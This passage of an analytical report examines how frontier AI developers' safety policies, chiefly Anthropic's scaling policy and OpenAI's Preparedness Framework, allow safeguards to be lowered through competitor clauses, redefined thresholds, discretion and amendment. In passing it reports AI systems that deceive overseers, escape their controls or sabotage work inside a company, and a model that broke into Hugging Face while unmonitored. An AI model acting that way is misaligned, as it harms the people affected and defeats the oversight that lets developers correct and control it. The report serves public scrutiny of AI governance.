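Even the recommended level of security depends on other companies. Anthropic would set it according to the strongest likely attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime, so developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

Williams and Freund say that, overall, Anthropic changed its baseline. It used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and will add the stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in use, so the change affects future models. But Anthropic had promised the most for those models under its old policy, and they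 are also the ones for which it will know least about its rivals. When it is unsure, it can now leave out the stronger safeguards, as Tern can under its raising clause.

### What would raise the safeguards again

An appendix to Anthropic's policy lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a commitment. The table gives the exact wording from version 3.4 (July 2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises | Limit on the cost |
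|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed | The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can | No limit on the delay, but Anthropic has to match its rivals only as far as it can tell |
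| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is in use and is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Applies only if Anthropic's cost would be comparable to the competitor's or lower; no promise to delay |

The only two promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and better algorithms together amount to a ninefold increase in scale in a normal year. A year at double speed would bring two normal years of progress, an 81-fold increase.

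If Anthropic has such a model and a careless rival is about to have one too, the appendix requires no delay. Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first promise to apply, and the rival's weak safeguards rule out the second. This is the kind of competitive race that worries Anthropic most. One careless company close to the frontier is enough to remove the requirement to delay, however careful all the others are.

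The standard of evidence also favours going ahead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. Companies reveal little about models still in training, so strong evidence about every serious competitor would be hard to get. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends this choice by arguing that a promise to pause unless Anthropic had positive evidence of its competitors' safety could commit the company to a large sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. He regards the appendix more as a statement of intentions than as a solution to the coordination problem. That description is fair, and it means the appendix cannot serve the purpose of the old commitment.

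The third promise is easier to use. If a rival publishes a better filter that Anthropic could build for about the same money, Anthropic has to try to build it. Williams and Freund call this promise a valuable addition and hope other companies will copy it.

Anthropic can also go beyond what the appendix requires. Since April 2026, its policy has stated explicitly that the company may consider pausing in other situations, and in the current text the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The delay it announced in November seems to be such a pause.

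The old footnote's reasoning also survives in the rules for Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the total risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal risk is small, it must compare itself with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These duties are more detailed than those in the footnote. Anthropic defines marginal risk relative to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems, but much of the dispute is over whether those risks are unavoidable.

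### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a more careful clause for lowering safeguards. Another developer could build or release a model with High or Critical capability in an area such as cybersecurity without comparable safeguards. If this raises the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, provided it meets four conditions.

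OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has actually done this. A forecast is not enough, whereas Anthropic's footnote allowed one. The condition is probably easiest to meet for a public model, which OpenAI's staff could test themselves. They would find it much harder to confirm how well a competitor guards its weights or monitors a model that it uses only internally.

OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It therefore has to check what Anthropic assumes about marginal risk. But OpenAI does the checking itself, and the clause gives no measure of "meaningfully". An increase could seem trivial compared with the risk from a reckless competitor and still be large by ordinary standards.

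The company has to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, although it is unclear from the clause whether it must do so before the weaker safeguards take effect. Finally, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. This sets a minimum, which Anthropic's footnote lacked, but the minimum drops if the other developer's safeguards are weaker. If Gull has no filter at all, Tern could satisfy this condition with a poor one, and only the judgement about overall risk could prevent that. The clause also has no rule for restoring the old safeguards if the other developer improves its own.

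OpenAI can also take competitors into account in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. The framework doesn't specify whether this should make the group stricter, because the world is already more dangerous, or more lenient, because one more model adds little risk. If the group became more lenient, OpenAI would be responding to a rival's carelessness without clearly having to meet any of the four conditions. The public announcement would then be a weak check, because OpenAI could reach a similar result through an internal assessment.

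Meta's "uniquely" test has a similar effect without a separate clause, because a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's model below the threshold. The fixed baselines in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds avoided this. Their competitor clauses reintroduced the comparison with rivals, but at least made it explicit.

A company that openly used either lowering clause would have to say so, which makes this one of the easier exceptions for outsiders to check. In February, Anthropic instead used its power to amend its policy. Williams and Freund describe three options it had: keep the pause commitment and honour it, keep it and trigger the escape clause when necessary, or drop it and explain why. Anthropic dropped it in anticipation of a situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race on, but which it said at the time had "not yet arisen".

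### The case for depending on others

Anthropic argues that total risk depends on all the leading developers, that less careful developers take the lead if one pauses alone, and that having a careful developer at the frontier makes the world safer. It concludes that it should promise the most expensive safeguards only if others adopt them too.

Hardly anyone disputes that total risk depends on every developer, but people disagree about what this excuses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by describing a scenario in which others go ahead and Anthropic adds no risk of its own. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that reality "does not grade on a curve". A company that is only slightly better than a reckless competitor may still be acting recklessly. He also points out that the old footnote assumed Anthropic would contribute little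 to the risk, while the company is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first. This objection is damaging because a company in the lead can't use a rival's stronger model as an excuse.

Whether a lone pause would hand the lead to worse companies depends on how long it lasts. The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, less than the few months that often separate the leading American companies. Karnofsky had much longer pauses in mind. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within about two years the company would reach thresholds at which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something just as disruptive. A company that stopped for years would almost certainly lose its lead, so the concern is plausible for the pauses the old policy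 might have required, but it is a poor argument against a pause of a few weeks.

A pause might also change what other companies do. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Outsiders have more reason to take a warning seriously when the company loses money by pausing than when it reports an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

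Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look deluded and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in future, but he doubts that Anthropic could convince others of the danger as soon as it became convinced itself. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay, which is some evidence against his view that pausing would make the company look foolish. However, the delay was short, and OpenAI's incidents had by then made the danger much easier to believe.

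Critics also object that Anthropic treats political will as something it cannot influence. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom thezvi quotes, argues that leading developers help to create it and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic's own logic requires it to push harder for regulation. The law that Amodei proposed in November partly addresses this criticism, though he still opposes a general pause.

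The evidence that a careful developer at the frontier makes the world safer is mixed. Anthropic's policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and lawmakers in California and New York later built on the idea. Karnofsky also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks. But the policy had these effects when many people took its commitments to be firm. If Anthropic influences others by example, looser commitments should give it less influence. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will now weaken their own promises without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

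The premise also has no obvious limit. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that a company can never decide not to race if it believes its participation makes the race better. A developer becomes less careful as it drops safeguards to keep up, and at some point its participation no longer helps. Anthropic doesn't say where that point is, and it has a strong commercial interest in believing the point is far away.

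Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify everything Anthropic changed. They give no reason to avoid promises that are easy to keep, and Williams and Freund suggest two that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did. These are a minimum investment in its safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. The premises are also compatible with Anthropic's old arrangement, which set high safeguards and included a clause allowing the company to lower them. To explain why it now starts with lower safeguards, Anthropic needs a further argument, about incentives.

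### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Williams and Freund report that the company cited this incentive not to declare a crossing as another justification for the change. They add that relying on the escape clause would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Karnofsky expects staff to write more honest reports when an uncomfortable conclusion no longer has drastic consequences.

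This is a real problem. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that assessments like the one of Claude Opus 4.6 were becoming more subjective. The more subjective the assessments are, the more easily the incentive could affect them, though the admission doesn't show that it did.

Removing the consequence is a drastic solution, though. A company could instead let someone with less at stake decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic also still has a reason to put off concluding that a model is highly capable, because its remaining promises to delay take effect only when it reaches that conclusion.

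### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Much of the anger in February concerned what people thought Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says some also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the first policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment. He now says he was describing the conditions at the time, not promising that they would never change.

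Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company always reserved the right to revise its policy and that the escape clause was public. Williams and Freund give weight to the clause, but they also say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. thezvi compares the old clause to glass that a company breaks in an emergency. A reader who had studied the clause closely would have expected Anthropic to lower its safeguards after a rival did something dangerous, but would have found no reason in it to expect Anthropic to lower its starting point before that happened.

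Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks the new policy is better, concedes that the company and many of its staff, himself included, made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He also says that staff could follow discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Outsiders therefore relied on the old commitment for about a year while people inside the company considered how to replace it.

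It is less clear how much harm this did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, suggests that Anthropic used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agrees that the commitments played some part in recruitment but disputes the effect on regulation. Karnofsky thinks the claims that people relied on the promise are probably partly true, but is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen.

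The physicist Max Tegmark made the complaint as a joke, contrasting an Anthropic that asked for trust in 2024 with one that answered "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026. Several of the harshest critics, however, did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka calls that policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he objects that people should still hold a company accountable for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the right decision. This is reasonable, because a company that faces no consequences for abandoning a bad promise has little reason to be careful about making the next one.

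thezvi draws a practical conclusion and treats Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent. He has also said what would change his mind. If Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at an important cost to itself, he will admit publicly that he was wrong. The November delay is the first serious candidate, although six weeks may be too short to count.

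## Exceptions through definitions, discretion and amendment

A developer can also avoid a safeguard through a definition, a vague adjective, the choice of who decides, or a new version of the policy. No policy labels these as exceptions, so they are harder to find than competitor clauses, which mention competitors explicitly.

### Who counts as an attacker

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, made only one change: it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The footnote that contains this exclusion also excludes any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic activated the standard eight days after the change took effect, when it released Claude Opus 4.

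Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" by access, not skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request it. A junior engineer with the right permissions would qualify. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that outsiders did not know how many employees this covered, and that it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be well protected against criminal gangs, as ASL-3 requires, without also being protected against these employees, since hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. And he thought it wrong to relax a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

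Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks matter more than theft concerned only biological weapons. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. For those models, Anthropic argued that the main danger was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which does not require theft. If theft hardly matters for these models, it is hard to see why the policy required a standard against it. Anthropic added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so the change made little difference to the risk. It did not say how many, and a single employee could be enough to steal a model.

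Anthropic's actual security may have been better than the new standard. In October 2024 it had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included a programme against insider threats, approval by several people for access to the weights, and simulated attacks by insiders. The footnote left those plans in place but reduced what Anthropic had to do, and therefore what outsiders could count on. The headline promise of protection against most attackers stayed the same.

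Whether OpenAI's framework covers a release depends on a forecast. The framework applies to any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, and the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. A safeguard that applies only to models a company expects to be dangerous will miss models whose capabilities it underestimates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face in July was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Nobody seems to have used the low estimate as an excuse to skip the monitoring.

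### A threshold that kept moving

The definition of the threshold for automated AI research matters most, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on it. Anthropic has revised that threshold twice since version 3.0 of its policy.

The February 2026 text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning. That condition is harder to meet because, as the policy notes, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its pace.

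In July, Anthropic addressed the case in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without the tools, and they keep it at the earlier ninefold, then AI has doubled the pace, because two years of threefold gains make a ninefold one. Under the new text, this doesn't meet the threshold, because progress is no faster than in earlier years. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might well stay steady. This position is coherent, but it also means that AI could be doing half the work of progress without meeting the threshold, and that a shortage of computer chips could keep the threshold from being met.

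The new wording took effect on 8 July, and within about four months Anthropic said it had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic reported meeting the threshold five days later, in a stock-market filing to investors.

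Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as saying in that filing that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The newsletter lists a bot as co-author, but it quotes the filing directly. In a safety report dated the day before, Anthropic said that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

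Both statements can be true, but they leave the consequences unclear. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model, but it says it hasn't released such a model. The promises to delay extend slightly further, to models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November decision may have brought one of those promises closer to applying. Whether it applies would still depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. A company can therefore announce that it has met its most serious threshold and take on very few obligations as a result.

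### How much is "sufficiently"?

OpenAI may release a model at the High threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not define how unlikely such harm must be.

This omission gives reviewers wide discretion. If safeguards reduce the chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people to 1 in 100 a year, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. At 1 in 10,000, it is half a death a year. One group of reviewers could judge the safeguards sufficient at 1 in 100 while another insisted on 1 in 10,000, and both would be applying the framework correctly.

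OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. These requirements are procedural. Staff must write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each to a safeguard, presents evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. This is useful because it forces staff to write down what they are relying on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, prefers the 2025 structure to the old one overall but objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

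Under its framework, OpenAI's staff already have to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a level it has to reach. So OpenAI should have numbers at least for its safeguards, though it could fairly answer that a precise limit on the chance of an AI-assisted attack would be false precision, because nobody knows how to calculate that chance. It hasn't promised to publish the safeguard numbers, and outsiders learn only that the safeguards passed.

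Anthropic relies on a similar phrase in its recommendations for the industry, where it asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and concludes that outside bodies should eventually judge these arguments. Until they do, each company decides whether its own argument is strong.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

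A vague standard is hard to break, but a more definite requirement led to an open dispute in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that its framework requires at this level. These safeguards protect against a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving its overseers. The group also alleged a breach of California's Senate Bill 53. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied any violation. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex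 had that autonomy.

The dispute was over the phrase "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's table. The column describing the risk says that a model able to escape its controls could undermine every other safeguard "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column, which lists what the company must do, requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" without making long-range autonomy a condition. The Midas Project read the phrase as part of an explanation of why the safeguards matter, and OpenAI read it as a limit on when they apply.

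A separate table makes the problem worse because the scope of one requirement is unclear. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. That wording covers every High model, but its placement in the row may limit it to High models that are also autonomous.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the requirement's text, since a company that wanted a condition there could easily have written one. OpenAI's reading does fit the requirement's purpose, because a model that can't act for long by itself has less opportunity to escape. But OpenAI offered that reading when the requirement was about to constrain it, and it could have clarified the text before the release with very little effort. When a developer resolves an ambiguity in its own favour afterwards, the effect is much like that of an exception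 nobody could have read in advance.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones, which The Midas Project argued could not rule the ability out. The framework lists long-range autonomy among its "research categories", many of which OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously. On OpenAI's reading, then, a firm requirement depends on a capability that the company cannot test for definitively, and the framework lacks the rule in Anthropic's old policy that doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold counts as crossing it.

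The critics also face a difficulty, because the requirement concerns large-scale use inside the company, while most of the attention went to the public release. OpenAI presumably used its own coding model widely, but outsiders would need internal records to show it.

### Advice that leaders may reject

OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the framework sets no criteria for rejecting them. Leaders could use this power to require more or less caution than the group advised.

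A rejection could also stay private. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, with limits for sensitive information. For major releases, it also promises to publish its own reasons for going ahead, which it may redact or summarise. It does not promise to disclose any advice from the group against a release. There is no well-known case of OpenAI's leaders overruling the group on a launch, which may mean that it has never happened or that nobody outside the company heard about it.

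It is reasonable for the final decision to rest with someone who answers for the whole company, since advisers can be wrong too. Still, the framework steers even the advice towards release, because it requires the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group may therefore have softened its advice before a leader considers rejecting it.

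The group's role has since become less clear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out three stages (research, internal use and external release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. It also says that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas the framework makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards of each release it covers. "May be reviewed" could be loose wording in a blog post, or it could mean that some decisions no longer go to the group and the framework hasn't been updated to match.

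At Anthropic, one employee holds several of these powers. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on models together with the chief executive, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and helps to propose amendments. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose at Anthropic, the officer could decide what the text meant and then suggest clearer wording. Staff who think the officer has broken the policy can report this to someone else, including a board member.

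### Nine versions of one policy

Amendment is the broadest exit. Anthropic's changelog makes it possible to check in which direction the company has used it.

The table below covers every change that the changelog lists separately, except fixes to style and terminology. It classifies each change by comparing how the old and new texts would apply to the same model with the same test results. A change is looser if it lets Anthropic do something the old text ruled out, or lets it test, protect or share less. It is tighter if Anthropic must do more, and neutral if the direction is unclear or mixed. A clarification is looser if it rules out the stricter of two plausible readings.

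| Version | Looser | Tighter | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | 6: an autonomy threshold becomes a mere checkpoint; tests every six months, not three; fewer fixed test methods; general standards replace lists of safeguards; narrower basic security standard; lighter safeguards for trusted users | 3: new threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; more internal criticism and outside advice | 2: new meaning of "ASL"; a reasoned case replaces tests fixed in advance |
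| 2.1, March 2025 | 0 | 1: new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | 2: AI research threshold splits in two; a duty to rethink thresholds replaces a duty to define the next level's tests early |
| 2.2, May 2025 | 1: more insiders excluded | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not itemised |
| 3.1, April 2026 | 1: AI research threshold takes the harder of two meanings | 0 | 2: use of staff feedback; freedom to pause stated openly |
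| 3.2, April 2026 | 0 | 3: the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings | 0 |
| 3.3, May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2: revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons; revised rules for reports between Risk Reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | 4: steady progress no longer meets the AI research threshold; the full Risk Report goes to at least 200 employees, not all cleared staff; it may describe the company as of 30 days earlier; outside reviewers may each see only part | 1: Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | 0 |
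| Total | 12 | 8 | 8 |

Of the 28 changes, 12 loosened the policy and 8 tightened it. Nine of the 12 looser changes concern thresholds, tests or safeguards, while six of the eight tighter ones concern reports, advice and oversight. The changelog calls version 3.0, released in February, a comprehensive rewrite and does not break down its changes. In that version, Anthropic similarly dropped its general promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. Over three years, it has tended to give up limits on its actions and accept more duties to explain them.

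The count gives a three-month change in the testing schedule the same weight as a redefined threshold, and it covers only the changes Anthropic chose to list. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, Anthropic once promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, but version 2.1 replaced this with a promise to reconsider its thresholds at each upgrade. A strict reader would call that looser. Counting both of the mixed changes about tests as looser would make the tally 14 to 8.

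The pace has also picked up. Five of the nine versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Anthropic made some amendments after failing to follow the old text. In its October 2024 review, the company reported three lapses besides the round of tests that finished three days late. It had replaced its autonomy tests, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish a required safety margin, meant to show that a model was well short of a threshold. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case.

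Anthropic's remedies for three of the four lapses included changing the policy. It lengthened the testing interval, resolved the ambiguity about new tests and stopped requiring the fixed margin. For the fourth lapse, the missing techniques, it changed only its practice and began to track the gaps. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders would not have found, but a company that changes a rule after breaking it can appear fully compliant soon afterwards.

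Few rules limit Anthropic's power to amend its policy. The board must approve changes, and Anthropic must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect and record what changed. It doesn't have to give advance notice or show that the new text is as safe as the old. Anthropic does promise to "strive to avoid" making a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious just because it can't meet the goal, but it makes no such promise about the policy itself.

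The Roadmap also shows how a developer can change its plans openly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method that finds at least as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all participants in its public reward programme combined. The target was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported meeting it on 6 October. Readers can compare the goal with the reported result, but Anthropic itself judged whether the goal was met.

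### OpenAI's missing rewrite

OpenAI has published only two versions of its framework. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, described as a "living document", appeared in December 2023. Version 2 followed in April 2025 and made many changes at once.

The main rule for releases became more dependent on judgement. Under the beta version, OpenAI scored each model after applying safeguards and could release it only if it scored medium or lower. Under version 2, OpenAI can release a model that remains at High if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI explained that reducing risk doesn't generally require reducing capability, which is true because a dangerous model with a good filter may be safer than a weaker model without one. OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had not been useful in practice.

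Version 2 also covers fewer dangers in full. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, to the research categories, where most of the responses are plans for further study. It removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that society as a whole has to deal with it and that it doesn't fit the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi finds this argument unconvincing and recalls the beta version's Critical level, which described a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. It's difficult to see why such a model could not cause harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind.

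Other changes tightened the framework. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category, described more fully how it gets a model's best performance in tests, and introduced separate reports on safeguards. The forum post on the rewrite describes the framework's treatment of misalignment inside the company as much better than the single sentence in the beta version, but raises the concern that only the cyber category triggers the relevant safeguards. The Midas Project and OpenAI later disagreed over this provision.

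On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company said that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by late November. When it declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, its announcement linked to the April 2025 version, even though OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. Its November post describes new procedures but no new framework. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit laws in California and the EU and calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

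OpenAI has been slow to update its framework, although critics usually worry that developers amend too easily. Since July, OpenAI has introduced mandatory monitoring, formal safety cases and training without internet access, none of which seems to be in the framework. These measures may well protect people better than anything in the 2025 text, but OpenAI could drop them without an amendment because it never promised them there.

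### The case for amendment

Those who defend amendment start from how little anyone knew in 2023. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's ability to survive and copy itself would trigger stronger safeguards. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for those safeguards. The policy's original safety margin depended on staff being able to predict how much more capable a model would be after a sixfold increase in scale, but the science of testing turned out not to support such predictions. If Anthropic had kept these rules, it would have spent its effort on tests it knew to be poor.

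Honesty is another reason to allow amendments. Williams and Freund conclude that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. A developer that can't amend a bad rule may interpret it away, and outsiders are less likely to notice that than a new version with a changelog. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this, because OpenAI's preferred condition would have been much easier to criticise if the company had proposed it in advance as an amendment instead of claiming that an old sentence already meant it.

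These arguments are strong for changes to how a company measures risk, but weaker for changes to how much protection it owes once it has measured the risk. Replacing a useless test leaves the rule's aim intact, whereas excluding a group of thieves from those the company must guard against changes that aim. Anthropic dropped its fixed safety margin about seven months before it first activated ASL-3, and excluded more insiders eight days before activation. The later change may still have been correct, but its timing gives readers more reason to want evidence for it. thezvi concludes more broadly that the central principle of Anthropic's policy is trust, because the company can change the contents at any time.

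### What studies of the texts can show

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) applies affordance analysis, a systematic method from design research, to version 2 of the framework. The method classifies each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action. The paper compares the results with a large public catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT.

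"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" found that OpenAI asks for evaluations of only a small minority of catalogued AI risks. It also found that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. The title is justified in a strict sense, because leaders who can reject any recommendation can avoid any safeguard that depends on one. The finding about coverage is less damaging than it sounds, because OpenAI deliberately limits the framework to severe harms and a catalogue of all AI risks includes many that other policies should handle. Version 2 of the framework had dropped the "medium" label, so the finding about release applies to models that fall short of High.

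Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they used it to score 16 companies on public evidence of their conduct, as disclosed by the companies themselves. The average score was a little above half, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

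In the same year, one analysis gave OpenAI the best record on a set of promises, and another found that its policy guaranteed nothing. These results are compatible because Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's policy requires, while Wang and colleagues examined what the company had shown it was doing. Neither group observed OpenAI's safeguards directly. A company may score zero on the security of its model weights because it protects them badly, or because it protects them well and publishes nothing, which security staff often prefer.

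Expert grades combine both kinds of evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The other five companies received a D or D-. A panel of outside experts set the grades using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The edition predates Anthropic's February rewrite and all of OpenAI's halts, so its grades don't show whether either company has become more careful since.

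Coding a policy's text can show quite precisely what a developer may do without breaking the policy, and whether that freedom has grown from one version to the next, but not whether the developer uses it. For example, OpenAI stopped training in July and September 2026 when its framework probably didn't require it to, which a study of the text alone would have missed. Judging conduct requires internal evidence. METR could question Anthropic's view of its own threshold because Anthropic gave it a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of unpublished data. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

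## How exceptions combine, within one policy and between companies

Stacking several exceptions to the same commitment can weaken it, even if each exception is reasonable. The argument for this has four premises: each exception is available some of the time, a developer needs only one, exceptions are available most often under competitive pressure, and that is when the commitment matters most. If all four are true, a policy can hold most of the time and still fail when it is most needed.

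Erosion can mean that a commitment becomes less likely to bind, that leaving it becomes cheaper, or that outsiders can rely on it less.

### Are the premises true?

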